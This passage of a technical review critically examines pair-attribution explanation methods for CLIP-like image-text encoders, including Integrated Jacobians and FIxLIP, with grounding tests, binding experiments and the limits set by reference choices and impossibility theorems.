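| Integrated Jacobians | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The plain Grad-ECLIP maps score exactly the predicted 0.25. Recalculating the maps with words hidden raises their scores to the level of the purpose-built second-order methods, and on CLIP the best meta-attributions beat both of those methods. The best first-order method to start from varies by model.

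Integrated Jacobians scores 0.86 on CLIP but below 0.5 on SigLIP 2, about what random signs would give. Other methods score up to 0.91 on SigLIP 2, so the problem must lie in Integrated Jacobians or in how Baniecki and colleagues adapted it to that encoder, which Moeller and colleagues had not tested. The method may fail because SigLIP 2 has a different pooling layer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

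### Why the leader here does poorly on joint deletion

On CLIP ViT-B/32, Integrated Jacobians beats FIxLIP at recognition but does clearly worse when the test removes patches and words together. The recognition score counts only word-patch pairs, so it isn't lowered when the method leaves out the other effects that matter in the removal test.

A small model with two words, "photo" and "dog", and two patches, D showing the dog and G showing grass, illustrates how much the results can differ. The word "photo" adds 3 points whatever the image shows, and "dog" and D together add 2 points when both are visible. An explanation that assigns 2 to the pair "dog"–D and 0 to every other pair describes the word-patch pairs perfectly, so its recognition score is 1.

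In joint deletion, the explanation has to pick the best and worst sets of each size:

- For one feature, the best choice is "photo", which scores 3. The explanation gives all four features a value of zero, so it can only guess.
- For two features, it picks "dog" and D, which score 2. Any set of two that includes "photo" would score 3.
- For three features, it correctly keeps "dog" and D but can't choose between "photo" and G, although "photo" brings the score to 5 and G leaves it at 2.

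If it breaks ties at random, the area between its curves averages 0.7. An explanation that also gave "photo" its 3 points would have an area of 9 and the same recognition score of 1. Integrated Jacobians for CLIP is a reasonable choice for finding which region a word matched, but predicting the effect of removing something requires the terms it leaves out.

### Bad explanation or bad grounding?

When an attribution falls outside the box, the explanation may have misdescribed the model, or it may have correctly described a model that relies on the background. For example, if a photograph of a tennis player has a caption containing the word "racket", an explanation for that word might give 2 points to the patches in the racket's box and 5 to the court. If its highest value is on the court, it scores a miss, and its energy is 2/7, or 29%.

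Hiding each region with "racket" visible and again with it masked can tell these cases apart, because the difference between the two falls in the score is the joint effect of the word and the region. Here are made-up results for two models:

| | Fall with "racket" visible | Fall with "racket" masked | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, court hidden | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Model A, racket hidden | 3 | 1 | 2 |
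| Model B, court hidden | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, racket hidden | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The explanation is exactly right for model A, where the low energy reflects the model's behavior. It is wrong for model B, yet it gets the same Point Game score. An explanation that put all 7 points on the racket would get a perfect score for both models, even though it would be wrong for model A. The check relies on masked inputs, which cause problems of their own, but it compares the explanation with the model rather than with an annotator's box.

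Several earlier works make the same criticism of the pointing game for saliency maps. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that a method which always favours the foreground will score well whatever the model does. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an edge detector, which ignores the model but can still score highly. It also reports an experiment in which a barely noticeable change to a simple linear model moved the highest attribution to the top left corner of every image. Accuracy stayed the same, but the pointing game score dropped from 100% to 0%. The study concludes that researchers should blame such mismatches on the model, not the explanation.

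That conclusion is too general because it holds only if the explanation is correct. This is a reasonable assumption for a linear model, where the contributions are easy to calculate. For CLIP, we don't know whether the explanation is correct, and the SigLIP 2 results show that an explanation method can fail on a model that separates the objects well.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes the same temptation to judge attributions by human expectations in work on text. Researchers praised one method because it alone marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite", but the model may not have read the phrase as a person would. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that attributions that miss the object can be the most useful results, since they may reveal that a classifier relies on an unexpected part of the image.

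There is independent evidence that CLIP sometimes recognises objects by their surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues blocked attention to groups of image patches and found that CLIP recognised one water ouzel, a river bird, by the water around it. They also used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against new backgrounds. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, they attributed 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background. When they made the objects smaller, the share rose to 33.9%. Small objects are also the hardest targets in the Point Game, so some of the low scores for objects like snowboards may be due to CLIP using the background rather than to faulty attributions. These percentages also depend on an explanation method, but that method measures changes in CLIP's score directly.

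The words and boxes in the test also add some ambiguity. The COCO class is "tennis racket", so the tested words may include "tennis", which describes the court as well as the racket. An attribution from "tennis" to the court is arguably correct, but it counts as an error in the Point Game. "Baseball bat", one of the weakest classes, has the same problem. Conversely, the box around a racket held at an angle contains a good deal of court, and attribution to that part of the court counts as correct.

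Recognition is less sensitive to background because it counts attributions anywhere in the photograph. If CLIP matches "plane" to the sky around the plane, every sky patch counts toward the score. A model could therefore score highly on recognition and poorly in the Point Game, since it might distinguish a plane photograph from a pizza photograph by its sky.

Comparing several explanation methods on one model helps to identify a faulty method, as with SigLIP 2, but using one method to compare several models is riskier. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tested six image classifiers that first predict concepts people can name, such as parts of a bird, and then use them to choose a class. It ranked the classifiers by Point Game energy using three gradient-based methods. On one dataset of object parts, two of the methods produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94, but their correlations with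 the third were −0.37 and −0.26. On a bird dataset, the average correlation between methods was 0.16. Six models is a small sample, but the results suggest that which model appears best can depend heavily on the explanation method.

This matters for the fine-tuning results because Moeller and colleagues measured the change in each model only with Integrated Jacobians. The LAION model's rise from 63.3% to 83.2% probably reflects a real improvement, since the method, architecture and test photographs stayed the same. But fine-tuning could also have changed the hidden vectors so that Integrated Jacobians describes the model more accurately. Running FIxLIP or meta-attributions on the same model before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

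## Mismatches and context: what the attributions suggest about CLIP

Researchers have used pair attributions to argue that CLIP lowers its score for objects that don't match a word, that it associates verbs with the things they usually apply to, and that it links attributes such as colours and sides to the correct object. The last claim is the hardest to support with pairs because it involves at least two words and an image region.

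### Words paired with the wrong object

Moeller and colleagues selected COCO images containing at least two kinds of object that each appear exactly once. For a photograph of a dog and a ball, they added up the attributions between each word and each object's box. The matching pairs are "dog" with the dog's box and "ball" with the ball's box, and the other two combinations are cross-attributions. Matching attributions were positive in 97.1% of cases. Cross-attributions were negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% for a model fine-tuned on COCO. They conclude that CLIP models can "actively penalize mismatches". This is consistent with their experiment with hard negative captions, where replacing an object's word usually lowered the attribution to its box.

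About a third of the cross-attributions were not negative. Positive ones were common in correlated scenes such as tennis courts, bathrooms and kitchens, which also caused many of the grounding failures. Overlapping boxes may also contribute. A tennis player's box often contains the racket, so "racket" can have a positive total in the player's box even if every patch has the right value. As with the hard negative captions, the percentages ignore the size of the values.

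### What a negative value means

In Integrated Jacobians, a pair's attribution is negative when its patch vector and token vector point more than 90 degrees apart. That doesn't always mean that the patch lowers the score. Suppose the ball is the only part of the image that changes and "dog" is the only word in the caption, with these made-up scores:

| | "dog" | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Ball visible | 23 | 20 |
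| Ball hidden | 22 | 17 |

The ball adds one point to the score when the caption says "dog" and three when the caption is padding. The attribution is the mixed difference, 1 − 3 = −2, although the ball raises the score in both cases. A negative value means that the ball helps less with the word than without it. To conclude that the ball lowers the score, we must also assume that it has no effect on its own. Moeller and colleagues roughly assume this when they treat the reference scores as zero.

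Negative values can also come from normalisation, because anything that adds a new direction to the image vector shrinks its other coordinates. For example, suppose a blank image has the vector (0, 0, 1), a dog adds (1, 0, 0) and a ball adds (0, 1, 0). If "dog" has the vector (1, 0, 0), its match with the normalised image vector is 0.71 when only the dog is visible and 0.58 when the ball is there too. For the image with both, Integrated Jacobians gives the dog region 0.694 and the ball region −0.117.

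The negative value is correct, since the ball does lower the match, but a patch of grass with its own direction would get the same −0.117. Any additional content would have the same effect in this example, so the negative value doesn't come from the model recognising the ball as the wrong object for "dog". To show that CLIP penalises mismatches in particular, one would have to find that the other object's box gets a negative attribution more often than a box of similar size containing only background. Moeller and colleagues compare only the named objects, so their result shows that the attributions distinguish one object from another but not why the cross-attributions tend to be negative.

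The researchers behind *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* discard negative values altogether, calling them unreliable. One of them, Sebastian Padó, is also a co-author of the work that treats negative values as a finding about CLIP. To predict where people look, they set negative values to zero and scale the rest to add up to one. They compared this with three alternatives:

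| Treatment of the attributions | Models with a significant effect, out of four |
|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 4 |
| Shift all values so that the lowest object has zero | 3 |
| Apply a softmax | 2 |
| Leave unchanged | 0 |

This comparison is weak evidence that negative values are meaningless. Leaving the values unchanged also keeps their original scale, which seems to vary a lot between models, since the estimated effects then ranged from 0.226 to −4.42. The shift preserves the differences between negative values and still worked for three models. Gaze also can't be negative, so setting negative values to zero is reasonable for predicting it. But the remaining values no longer add up to the mixed difference, so they can't explain the score.

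### "The boy will eat"

The gaze study concerns a classic finding about how people understand speech. In a 1999 experiment, Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide recorded people's eye movements as they viewed a scene and listened to a sentence. When listeners heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at a cake before hearing the word "cake".

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders* applies Integrated Jacobians to the 18 scenes from that experiment. Each scene shows a person and four objects and has two sentences that differ in their verb. The verb fits only one of the objects in "The boy will eat the cake", but all four in "The boy will move the cake". The researchers added up the attributions for all words up to a given point, such as "the boy will eat", and measured how much fell on each object. Target preference is the share that falls on the cake minus the average share for the other objects.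 The effect of the verb is the target preference with "eat" minus the target preference with "move".

If CLIP's attributions resemble human gaze, this effect should be large at the verb and the following article, then fade at the noun, when both sentences have named the cake. The last column below shows how much the effect changes from the first position to the second (the interaction term).

| Model | Effect at "eat the" | Effect at "cake" | Change (p-value) |
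|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 | −0.007 | −0.269 (0.062) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 0.227 | 0.055 | −0.171 (0.141) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 0.263 | 0.115 | −0.147 (0.292) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DFN | 0.318 | −0.034 | −0.352 (0.014) |
| All four together | 0.267 | 0.033 | −0.235 (0.005) |

The effect at the verb is significant in every model, with p-values of 0.011 or lower. An effect of 0.262 means that "eat" raised the cake's lead over the other objects by about 26 percentage points more than "move" did. The effect at the noun is not significant in any model.

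The evidence that the effect fades is weaker. The change is negative in all four models but significant in only one, and the significant overall result comes from pooling them. The pooled analysis treats the models like four participants who saw the same 18 scenes. It lets target preference vary by scene, but not the effect of the verb. If "eat" works unusually well in one scene, the analysis counts that as four nearly separate pieces of evidence, so the pooled p-values are probably too small. The researchers call any generalisation beyond these four models tentative.

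They also tested a fifth model, a base-sized OpenCLIP model trained on DFN, but excluded it because its attributions to the target object were already negative at the verb. They regard this as an artefact of the model or their software. They may be right, but their reason for excluding the model is closely related to the outcome of the experiment. It is fair to say that the method worked on four of the five models they tried.

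Two baselines help locate the source of the effect. One predicts gaze from visual saliency, or how much each object stands out in the picture, and ignores the sentence, so it can't produce an effect of the verb. The other uses only OpenAI's text encoder and compares the sentence with a written label for each object. Its effect of 0.007 was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.081). The effect looks tiny partly because text vectors are all similar to each other, so the researchers compare test statistics instead. The test statistic was 1.78 for this baseline and at least 2.63 for the CLIP models. The text encoder may therefore supply some of the association between "eat" and "cake", but the effect is clearer when the image is involved.

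The best model failed to anticipate the target in two notable scenes. For "The woman will bathe the baby", the verb drew attribution to the woman, which makes sense because "the woman will bathe" normally means she will bathe herself. For "The chef will slice the fish", the model didn't find the fish even when the sentence named it.

The researchers acknowledge that their results may reflect a fixed association between "eat" and cakes, learned from captions, rather than a prediction based on the whole sentence. They add that the human experiment has the same ambiguity. A better test would use two edible objects, one more strongly associated with "eat" than the other, or keep the verb and change the person.

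### Does the value for "eat" depend on "cake"?

Another problem with the claim that CLIP favours the cake before processing the word "cake" is that the researchers didn't give CLIP the sentence one word at a time. They encoded the full sentence once, calculated attributions for all its tokens, and added up the values for "the boy will eat". They justify this by pointing out that CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on the tokens before it.

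This is true of the hidden vector at "eat", but the attribution also depends on the average derivative of the caption vector. The caption vector comes from the closing marker, so it depends on every token, including "cake". The marker's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight on "eat" depends on the weight on "cake". The derivative for "eat" can therefore change when a later word changes.

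A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one coordinate of the caption vector measures how well the caption fits a picture of a cake:

0.1 × eat + 0.4 × eat × cake

Each word is 1 when present and 0 when absent. For the full sentence, the coordinate is 0.5. Integrated Jacobians splits the joint effect of 0.4 equally between the two words, so "eat" gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the caption ended at "eat", it would get only 0.1, so two thirds of its value in the full sentence depends on a later word.

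The experiment's design removes part of this problem. Both sentences for a scene end with the same noun, so anything "cake" adds equally to "eat" and "move" cancels out. But a joint effect specific to "eat" and "cake", as in the example, doesn't cancel. Such an effect is plausible, since captions about people eating cake are common.

The researchers could check this by encoding "the boy will eat" as a complete caption. They could also replace the final "cake" with "train" and see whether the value for "eat" on the cake region changes. A full run of their experiment took two to ten minutes, so either check would be quick. Without such a check, the results support an association between verbs and objects in complete captions, but not the stronger claim that CLIP favours the cake from the first four words alone.

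### Which colour belongs to which object

Binding means keeping track of which attributes belong to which object. A model that only lists what is present can't distinguish "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere", because both captions contain the same words. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour.

CLIP behaves this way when it compares an image with a caption. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP matches an image to its correct caption or to one with the attributes swapped. On three synthetic datasets, CLIP picked the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

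The separate image and text vectors nevertheless contain the missing information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a fixed vector, to name the colour of a given object in a two-object scene. On CLEVR, a dataset of coloured shapes, the probes were 96% accurate on image vectors and 100% accurate on text vectors, where chance was 12%. The two encoders seem to store the information in different directions, since the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20.

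Multiplying the text vector by a learned matrix raised this similarity to 0.75. It also raised accuracy on swapped CLEVR captions from 58% to 95% on the test set, without changing either encoder. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%. Integrated Jacobians could help explain this improvement. If the model doesn't normalise the text vector again, multiplying each token vector by the same matrix gives the pair attributions for the corrected score. A user could then compare the attribution tables from before and after the correction.

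*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) examined how CLIP combines colours and shapes. If a scene's vector were the sum of separate vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere", swapping the colours would not change it. The swap would change the sum if there were instead one vector for "red cube" and another for "blue sphere". CLIP's vectors fit this second description somewhat better. In one dataset, sums of object vectors reproduced up to 92% of the variation in text vectors and 84% in image vectors, compared with 84% and 71% for sums of separate attributes.

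However, Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule by which CLIP builds the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube". They trained small networks to predict CLIP's image vectors from lists of colours and shapes. For combinations missing from the networks' training data, a probe identified the right objects from the predicted vectors less than 20% of the time. They suggest that each encoder learns its own code for particular combinations, which would explain why the codes don't match. When they trained dual encoders from scratch on enough synthetic combinations, binding generalised, and products of attribute vectors described the result better than sums.

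Image vectors also lose binding information in crowded scenes. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) probed DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, on scenes with 18 coloured shapes. Its class token held 48.5% of the information about which objects were present, while its patch vectors together held 92.2%. CLIP's score depends on a single image vector, which may lose similar information. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information a model contains, not what it uses.

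To improve binding, *Flow-CLIP* (2026) adds evidence from individual patches to the score of an unchanged CLIP model. It reaches 78.15% on ABC, a test of attribute binding, which is 3.39 points above the earlier FSC-CLIP. It does worse than FSC-CLIP when the swapped words name objects. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) instead changes CLIP's training and reports its largest gains on attribute binding.

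### Left, right and upside down

Rymarski and colleagues looked for binding directly in pair attributions. They applied ParseFIxLIP to BiomedCLIP with a breast image that contained a nodule, and changed the side named in the caption. When they treated the side and "breast" as one unit, the explanation linked that unit to the side the caption named. They conclude that BiomedCLIP can distinguish the left breast from the right, probably by its position in the image.

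The same example shows why this conclusion needs more evidence. The parser placed "breast" and "nodule" in separate units, so the test couldn't show whether BiomedCLIP connected the nodule with a side. An arrow pointing to the nodule also mattered more than the nodule itself.

In another test, Rymarski and colleagues turned a liver scan upside down, and BiomedCLIP's similarity score fell from 0.459 to 0.306. In the original scan, grouping the words strengthened the link to "the right lobe". In the rotated scan, printed numbers contributed most, and the model linked the words for a liver abscess to areas outside the liver. They attribute this to training images that nearly always show the body in a standard position.

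The drop shows that BiomedCLIP is sensitive to orientation, but not that it can distinguish left from right. Rotating the scan changes the appearance of every organ, so the score might fall just as much for a caption that never mentions left or right. A mirror image would be a better test, since it swaps the sides but keeps the body upright. Both the original and mirrored images could be scored against a "left" and a "right" caption. If BiomedCLIP links the side to the organ, the higher-scoring caption should change when the image is mirrored. The arrows and printed numbers would have to be removed first. Rymarski and colleagues present their tests as individual examples, so the results don't show how often BiomedCLIP matches the correct side.

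### Can pairs reveal a match between three elements?

A heatmap for "red" that covers a red cube does not show that the model binds the color to the object. A bag-of-words model would produce the same heatmap, because "red" matches red patches whether or not the model connects it with "cube".

Suppose an image shows a red cube and a blue sphere. In a bag-of-words model, each word adds one point through the object it describes. A binding model adds another point when a colour and the shape it modifies both fit the same object. Integrated Jacobians would split that point equally between the two words:

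| Pair | Bag of words, either caption | Binding, correct caption | Binding, swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" with the cube | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| "cube" with the cube | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| "blue" with the sphere | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| "sphere" with the sphere | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The two models have the same pattern of attributions for the correct caption, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would hide the only difference. The user can see the binding by comparing the tables for the correct and swapped captions. With the swapped caption, every value falls by 0.5 in the binding model but stays the same in the bag-of-words model.

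Integrated Jacobians suits this comparison because it subtracts the score each caption gets with the black image. For example, CLIP prefers "blue vintage car" for Zhang and colleagues' photograph of a green one. If CLIP scores that phrase higher whatever the image shows, it would also do so with the black image, and the subtraction would cancel the preference. Any remaining difference must depend on the photograph.

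Measuring the three-way effect itself, as in the "hot dog" example, is more direct. For a dual encoder, this effect is the dot product of two vectors. The first is the change in the image vector when the cube becomes visible, and the second is the part of the text vector that "red" and "cube" produce only in combination. Meta-attributions for two tokens and one patch measure a similar effect.

Context within the caption makes single pairs even harder to interpret. Integrated Jacobians starts its calculation late in the text encoder, where the hidden vector at "cube" may already contain information about "red". *TIE* (2026) traces much of this mixing to the encoder's first attention layer. In that layer, attention between an adjective and a noun separates related from unrelated pairs with a score of 0.98, where chance is 0.5. Most of that separation comes from related words being close together,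 and the score falls to 0.65 after adjusting for distance. Still, a high value for "cube" could partly be a value for "red cube", and the table wouldn't show whether it is.

Relations between objects involve more than a single word-region pair. "A dog to the left of a ball" has at least two nouns, a word for the relation and two image regions. *BindCLIP* (2026) gives some idea of when matching words to regions matters. Unlike CLIP, its model scores images and captions using a table that matches tokens to patches. *BindCLIP* replaced this table with one that had the same row and column totals but no information about which token went with which patch. Accuracy fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points on four kinds of spatial test, but by at most 2.6 points on tests that replaced objects or attributes, swapped roles or added negation. For BindCLIP, word-region matches matter most when the caption describes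 where things are. For ordinary CLIP, a pair attribution that places "dog" and "ball" on the right objects doesn't show that the model used the word "left".

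## How reference inputs, layers and theory limit the conclusions

A pair attribution can change even when the model, image and caption stay the same. Sarpong and Commey trace such changes in first-order methods to five choices: what counts as a missing feature, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of masks, and the rule for passing relevance back through a network. Pair methods involve the same choices. Integrated Jacobians needs a reference, a path and a layer, while FIxLIP needs a way of hiding features and a value for p.

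### The reference input

The methods represent missing content in different ways:

| Method | Missing image content | Missing text |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | Black image | Padding tokens |
| Interaction-CAM, one-step version | Hidden vectors of zeros | Hidden vectors of zeros |
| InteractionLIME, as Moeller and colleagues wrote it | Average colour of the image | Padding tokens |
| FIxLIP | Average colour of the training data | Blocked attention |

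None of these is neutral for every input. A black image, for example, looks a little like a night scene. Suppose a photograph of a black dog at night has a scaled score of 28 with its caption, and we calculate the mixed difference with two reference images (the scores are made up):

| Reference image | Photograph, caption | Reference, caption | Photograph, padding | Reference, padding | Mixed difference |
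|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 28 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Black | 28 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

The pair attributions from integrated Jacobians would add up to six points with the grey reference and only two with the black one. If the black image scored 26 with this caption, the total would be −1, even though the caption matches the image well. Moeller and colleagues treat such totals as approximations of the score, which is 28 with either reference.

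The reference also affects which patches can receive attribution. If a user applies Integrated Jacobians to pixels with a black reference, a completely black patch matches the reference, so it gets zero attribution even if the model relies on it heavily to recognise the dog. FIxLIP can similarly understate the importance of patches close to the average colour, because hiding them barely changes the image.

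Blocking attention to a word in the text leaves the later words in their original positions, but deleting the word shifts them to earlier positions. Baniecki and colleagues list deletion and replacement with an "unknown" token as alternatives worth considering.

Moeller and colleagues report results for only one pair of references. Sarpong and Commey list other possible references, including blurred images and samples from the training data. Reporting the range of each attribution across several references would show which ones depend on the choice of reference.

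### What a position contains at a late layer

Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden vectors from late layers that they attribute to are not strictly tied to the input at the same position. Attributing to the input itself is possible but takes a great deal of computation.

Suppose the ball in a photograph adds four points to the score through the word "ball", and the grass adds nothing. Suppose also that the grass position picks up information about the ball in the early layers, and the later layers get three quarters of that information from the grass position.

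| | Ball position | Grass position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the input | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Attribution to a late layer | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both rows are correct for their layer, but a user who sees the second row displayed as a heatmap would conclude that the model matches "ball" to grass. This could explain some of the grounding failures in correlated scenes. For example, an attribution on a tennis court might come from information about the racket that the model stored at a court position.

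Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found evidence that vision transformers store information this way. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, they studied several models, including one from OpenCLIP, and found that a small share of the patch vectors were unusually long, mostly in uniform background areas. Simple classifiers recovered a patch's position and pixels less accurately from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but recovered the class of the whole image more accurately. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added extra tokens called registers during training, the models used those instead and the long patch vectors disappeared.

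For Integrated Jacobians, this means a patch of empty sky could have a high attribution for "dog" because its position holds a summary of the image. Moeller and colleagues don't test for this. One test would be to apply the technique from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025), which moves the unusual activity to an added token without retraining the model. If the sky patch's high attribution moved to the added token, it probably came from stored information.

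FIxLIP does not require choosing a layer because it changes the pixels and measures the final score. Its values therefore apply to the input patches. However, its masks create many uniform patches, the kind that models tend to use to store information, so heavy masking may change where the model stores it.

### Effects of three or more features

A table of pairs has no entry for an effect that needs three features, such as "hot", "dog" and a sausage patch. How much this matters depends on the size of the group. Suppose the score rises only when every feature in a group is visible. The best possible fit with single features and pairs then captures the following share of the variation in the score across random masks:

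| Features that must all be visible | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 48% | 80% |
| 6 | 33% | 71% |

These percentages follow from FIxLIP's definition, assuming unlimited masks. Pairs approximate a three-way effect well but a six-way effect poorly at p = 0.5. A higher p improves the fit, but the pairs still don't show that the effect needs the whole group.

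Smaller patches can also turn pair effects into effects among more inputs. Reducing the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels splits each patch into four. If the model needs all four to recognise a ball, the pair effect between "ball" and the original patch becomes a five-way effect. This may be one reason FIxLIP was less faithful on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32, although models can often recognise an object from only part of it.

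With FIxLIP, a user can detect missing higher-order effects by checking how well the surrogate predicts scores for new masks. Integrated Jacobians does not reveal these effects, because it spreads them over the pairs and its attributions always add up to the mixed difference. Baniecki and colleagues describe efficient estimation of higher-order effects as a challenge for future work.

### The impossibility theorem

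Better references and more terms would not remove every limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, study what a user can infer from attributions about a model's behaviour near a particular input. For example, would increasing a feature slightly raise or lower the output? Their main theorem has four conditions:

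- The attribution method is complete. If there are several reference inputs, the total is measured from their average output.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some reference values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
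- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this when the behaviour of interest is itself piecewise linear.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Suppose a user applies a rule to their attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls. The rule's worst success rate on models whose output rises and its worst success rate on models whose output falls then add up to at most 100%, the same total as flipping a coin.

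Suppose a model f has one feature, with an actual value of x = 1 and a reference value of x = 0. A complete attribution method must assign that feature f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between the two values.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Attribution | Behaviour near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Falls |
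| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| D | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −2 | Rises |

Straight lines join the points. Models A, B and C have the same attribution but behave differently near x = 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone can distinguish A from B. Models A and D behave identically near x = 1 but have attributions of opposite sign.

The theorem is about what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but completeness and linearity are compatible, and several methods have both.

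It is also a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether attributions are informative for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions could be used to tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Results for integrated gradients also depended on the reference, and there was no way to know the right one in advance. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

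The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature. In the common CLIP models, a patch contains at least 196 pixels, and changing a whole patch can remove part of an object, so these results may not apply to patches.

### Does the theorem apply to pairs?

Moeller and colleagues cite Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a reason for caution about their own attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for single features and groups of features, not for pairs, but their argument also applies to Integrated Jacobians in simple cases.

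Suppose an image has one patch with value x, a caption has one word with value y, and the score is f(x) × y. Both reference values are 0 and both actual values are 1. The pair's attribution is the mixed difference f(1) − f(0), which is 1 in models A, B and C (see the table above). But with the word present, a small increase in x raises the score in A, lowers it in B and leaves it unchanged in C.

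With many patches, a pair's attribution is the product of a patch vector and a token vector. The patch vector is an integrated-gradients attribution for the image encoder, with one value per output coordinate. Bilodeau and colleagues' construction allows models with several outputs, so it can produce an image encoder with any chosen patch vector and any chosen behaviour near the input. If the token vector isn't zero, the pair attribution can therefore take any value.

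This argument covers dual encoders that use a plain dot product. CLIP normalises its vectors to length 1, so its encoders can't be piecewise linear in the way the construction requires, and the argument would need a separate proof for many patches. It still holds for one patch, because an encoder can move between the same two unit vectors along different curves. When the explanation starts from the second-to-last representation, it covers only the remaining layers, which may be less flexible than the theorem requires.

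The theorem doesn't apply directly to FIxLIP because FIxLIP's features are either visible or hidden, with no values in between, and its weighted Banzhaf version isn't complete. But FIxLIP has a similar limit because it uses only the scores of masked inputs. Two models with the same scores on all of those inputs would get the same explanation, even if changing a red ball to blue affected their scores differently.

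Removing a feature entirely can have a different effect from changing it slightly. In the one-patch example, the attribution equals the joint effect of restoring the patch and the word from their references. With more features, completeness no longer guarantees that each attribution equals such an effect. In the earlier example of min(x, y), integrated gradients assigned y zero attribution, even though setting y to zero would have reduced the output to zero.

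Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To test whether a feature matters near its current value, a user can try random nearby values and see whether the output changes. If each try has a 10% chance of revealing a change, 22 tries have a 90% chance of revealing it. The number of queries can grow quickly with more features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time. The mixed difference for one word and one image region needs only four scores, so a user can measure a particular match instead of relying on the full table.

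*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be at once faithful, stable across retrained models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose two equally good models use both a ball and the grass around it, but one relies more on the ball and the other more on the grass. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both models is wrong about one of them. This matters when a user generalizes from one CLIP model to CLIP models in general, because objects and their usual surroundings are often correlated in web images.

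### Randomisation checks

A randomisation check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working backwards. They also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation of what the model learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same after the later layers were randomised. Methods that multiply by the input can also keep visible outlines of objects, because the input hasn't changed.

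Neither Moeller and colleagues nor Baniecki and colleagues report a check of this kind, and no one else appears to have published one for Integrated Jacobians or FIxLIP. Baniecki and colleagues use the term "sanity check" for their test with four photographs in a grid, but that test leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Integrated Jacobians needs such a check more than FIxLIP does. It multiplies by the difference between the photograph's hidden vectors and those of the black image, and this difference may outline objects regardless of what the later layers have learned. Its attributions changed considerably after fine-tuning, which is some evidence that they depend on training. FIxLIP fits the model's scores directly, so its explanation must change if the scores on masked inputs change enough.

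For CLIP, one useful version would randomise only the text encoder. The patch vectors in Integrated Jacobians would stay the same, but the token vectors would no longer carry learned meanings. If the heatmap for "ball" still covered the ball as often as before, its position would not be evidence that CLIP matches the word to that region. Running the Point Game on these heatmaps would also give the chance level missing from the published results.

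Passing would not show that the attributions are correct, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still divide the score wrongly.

### What people can do with the explanations

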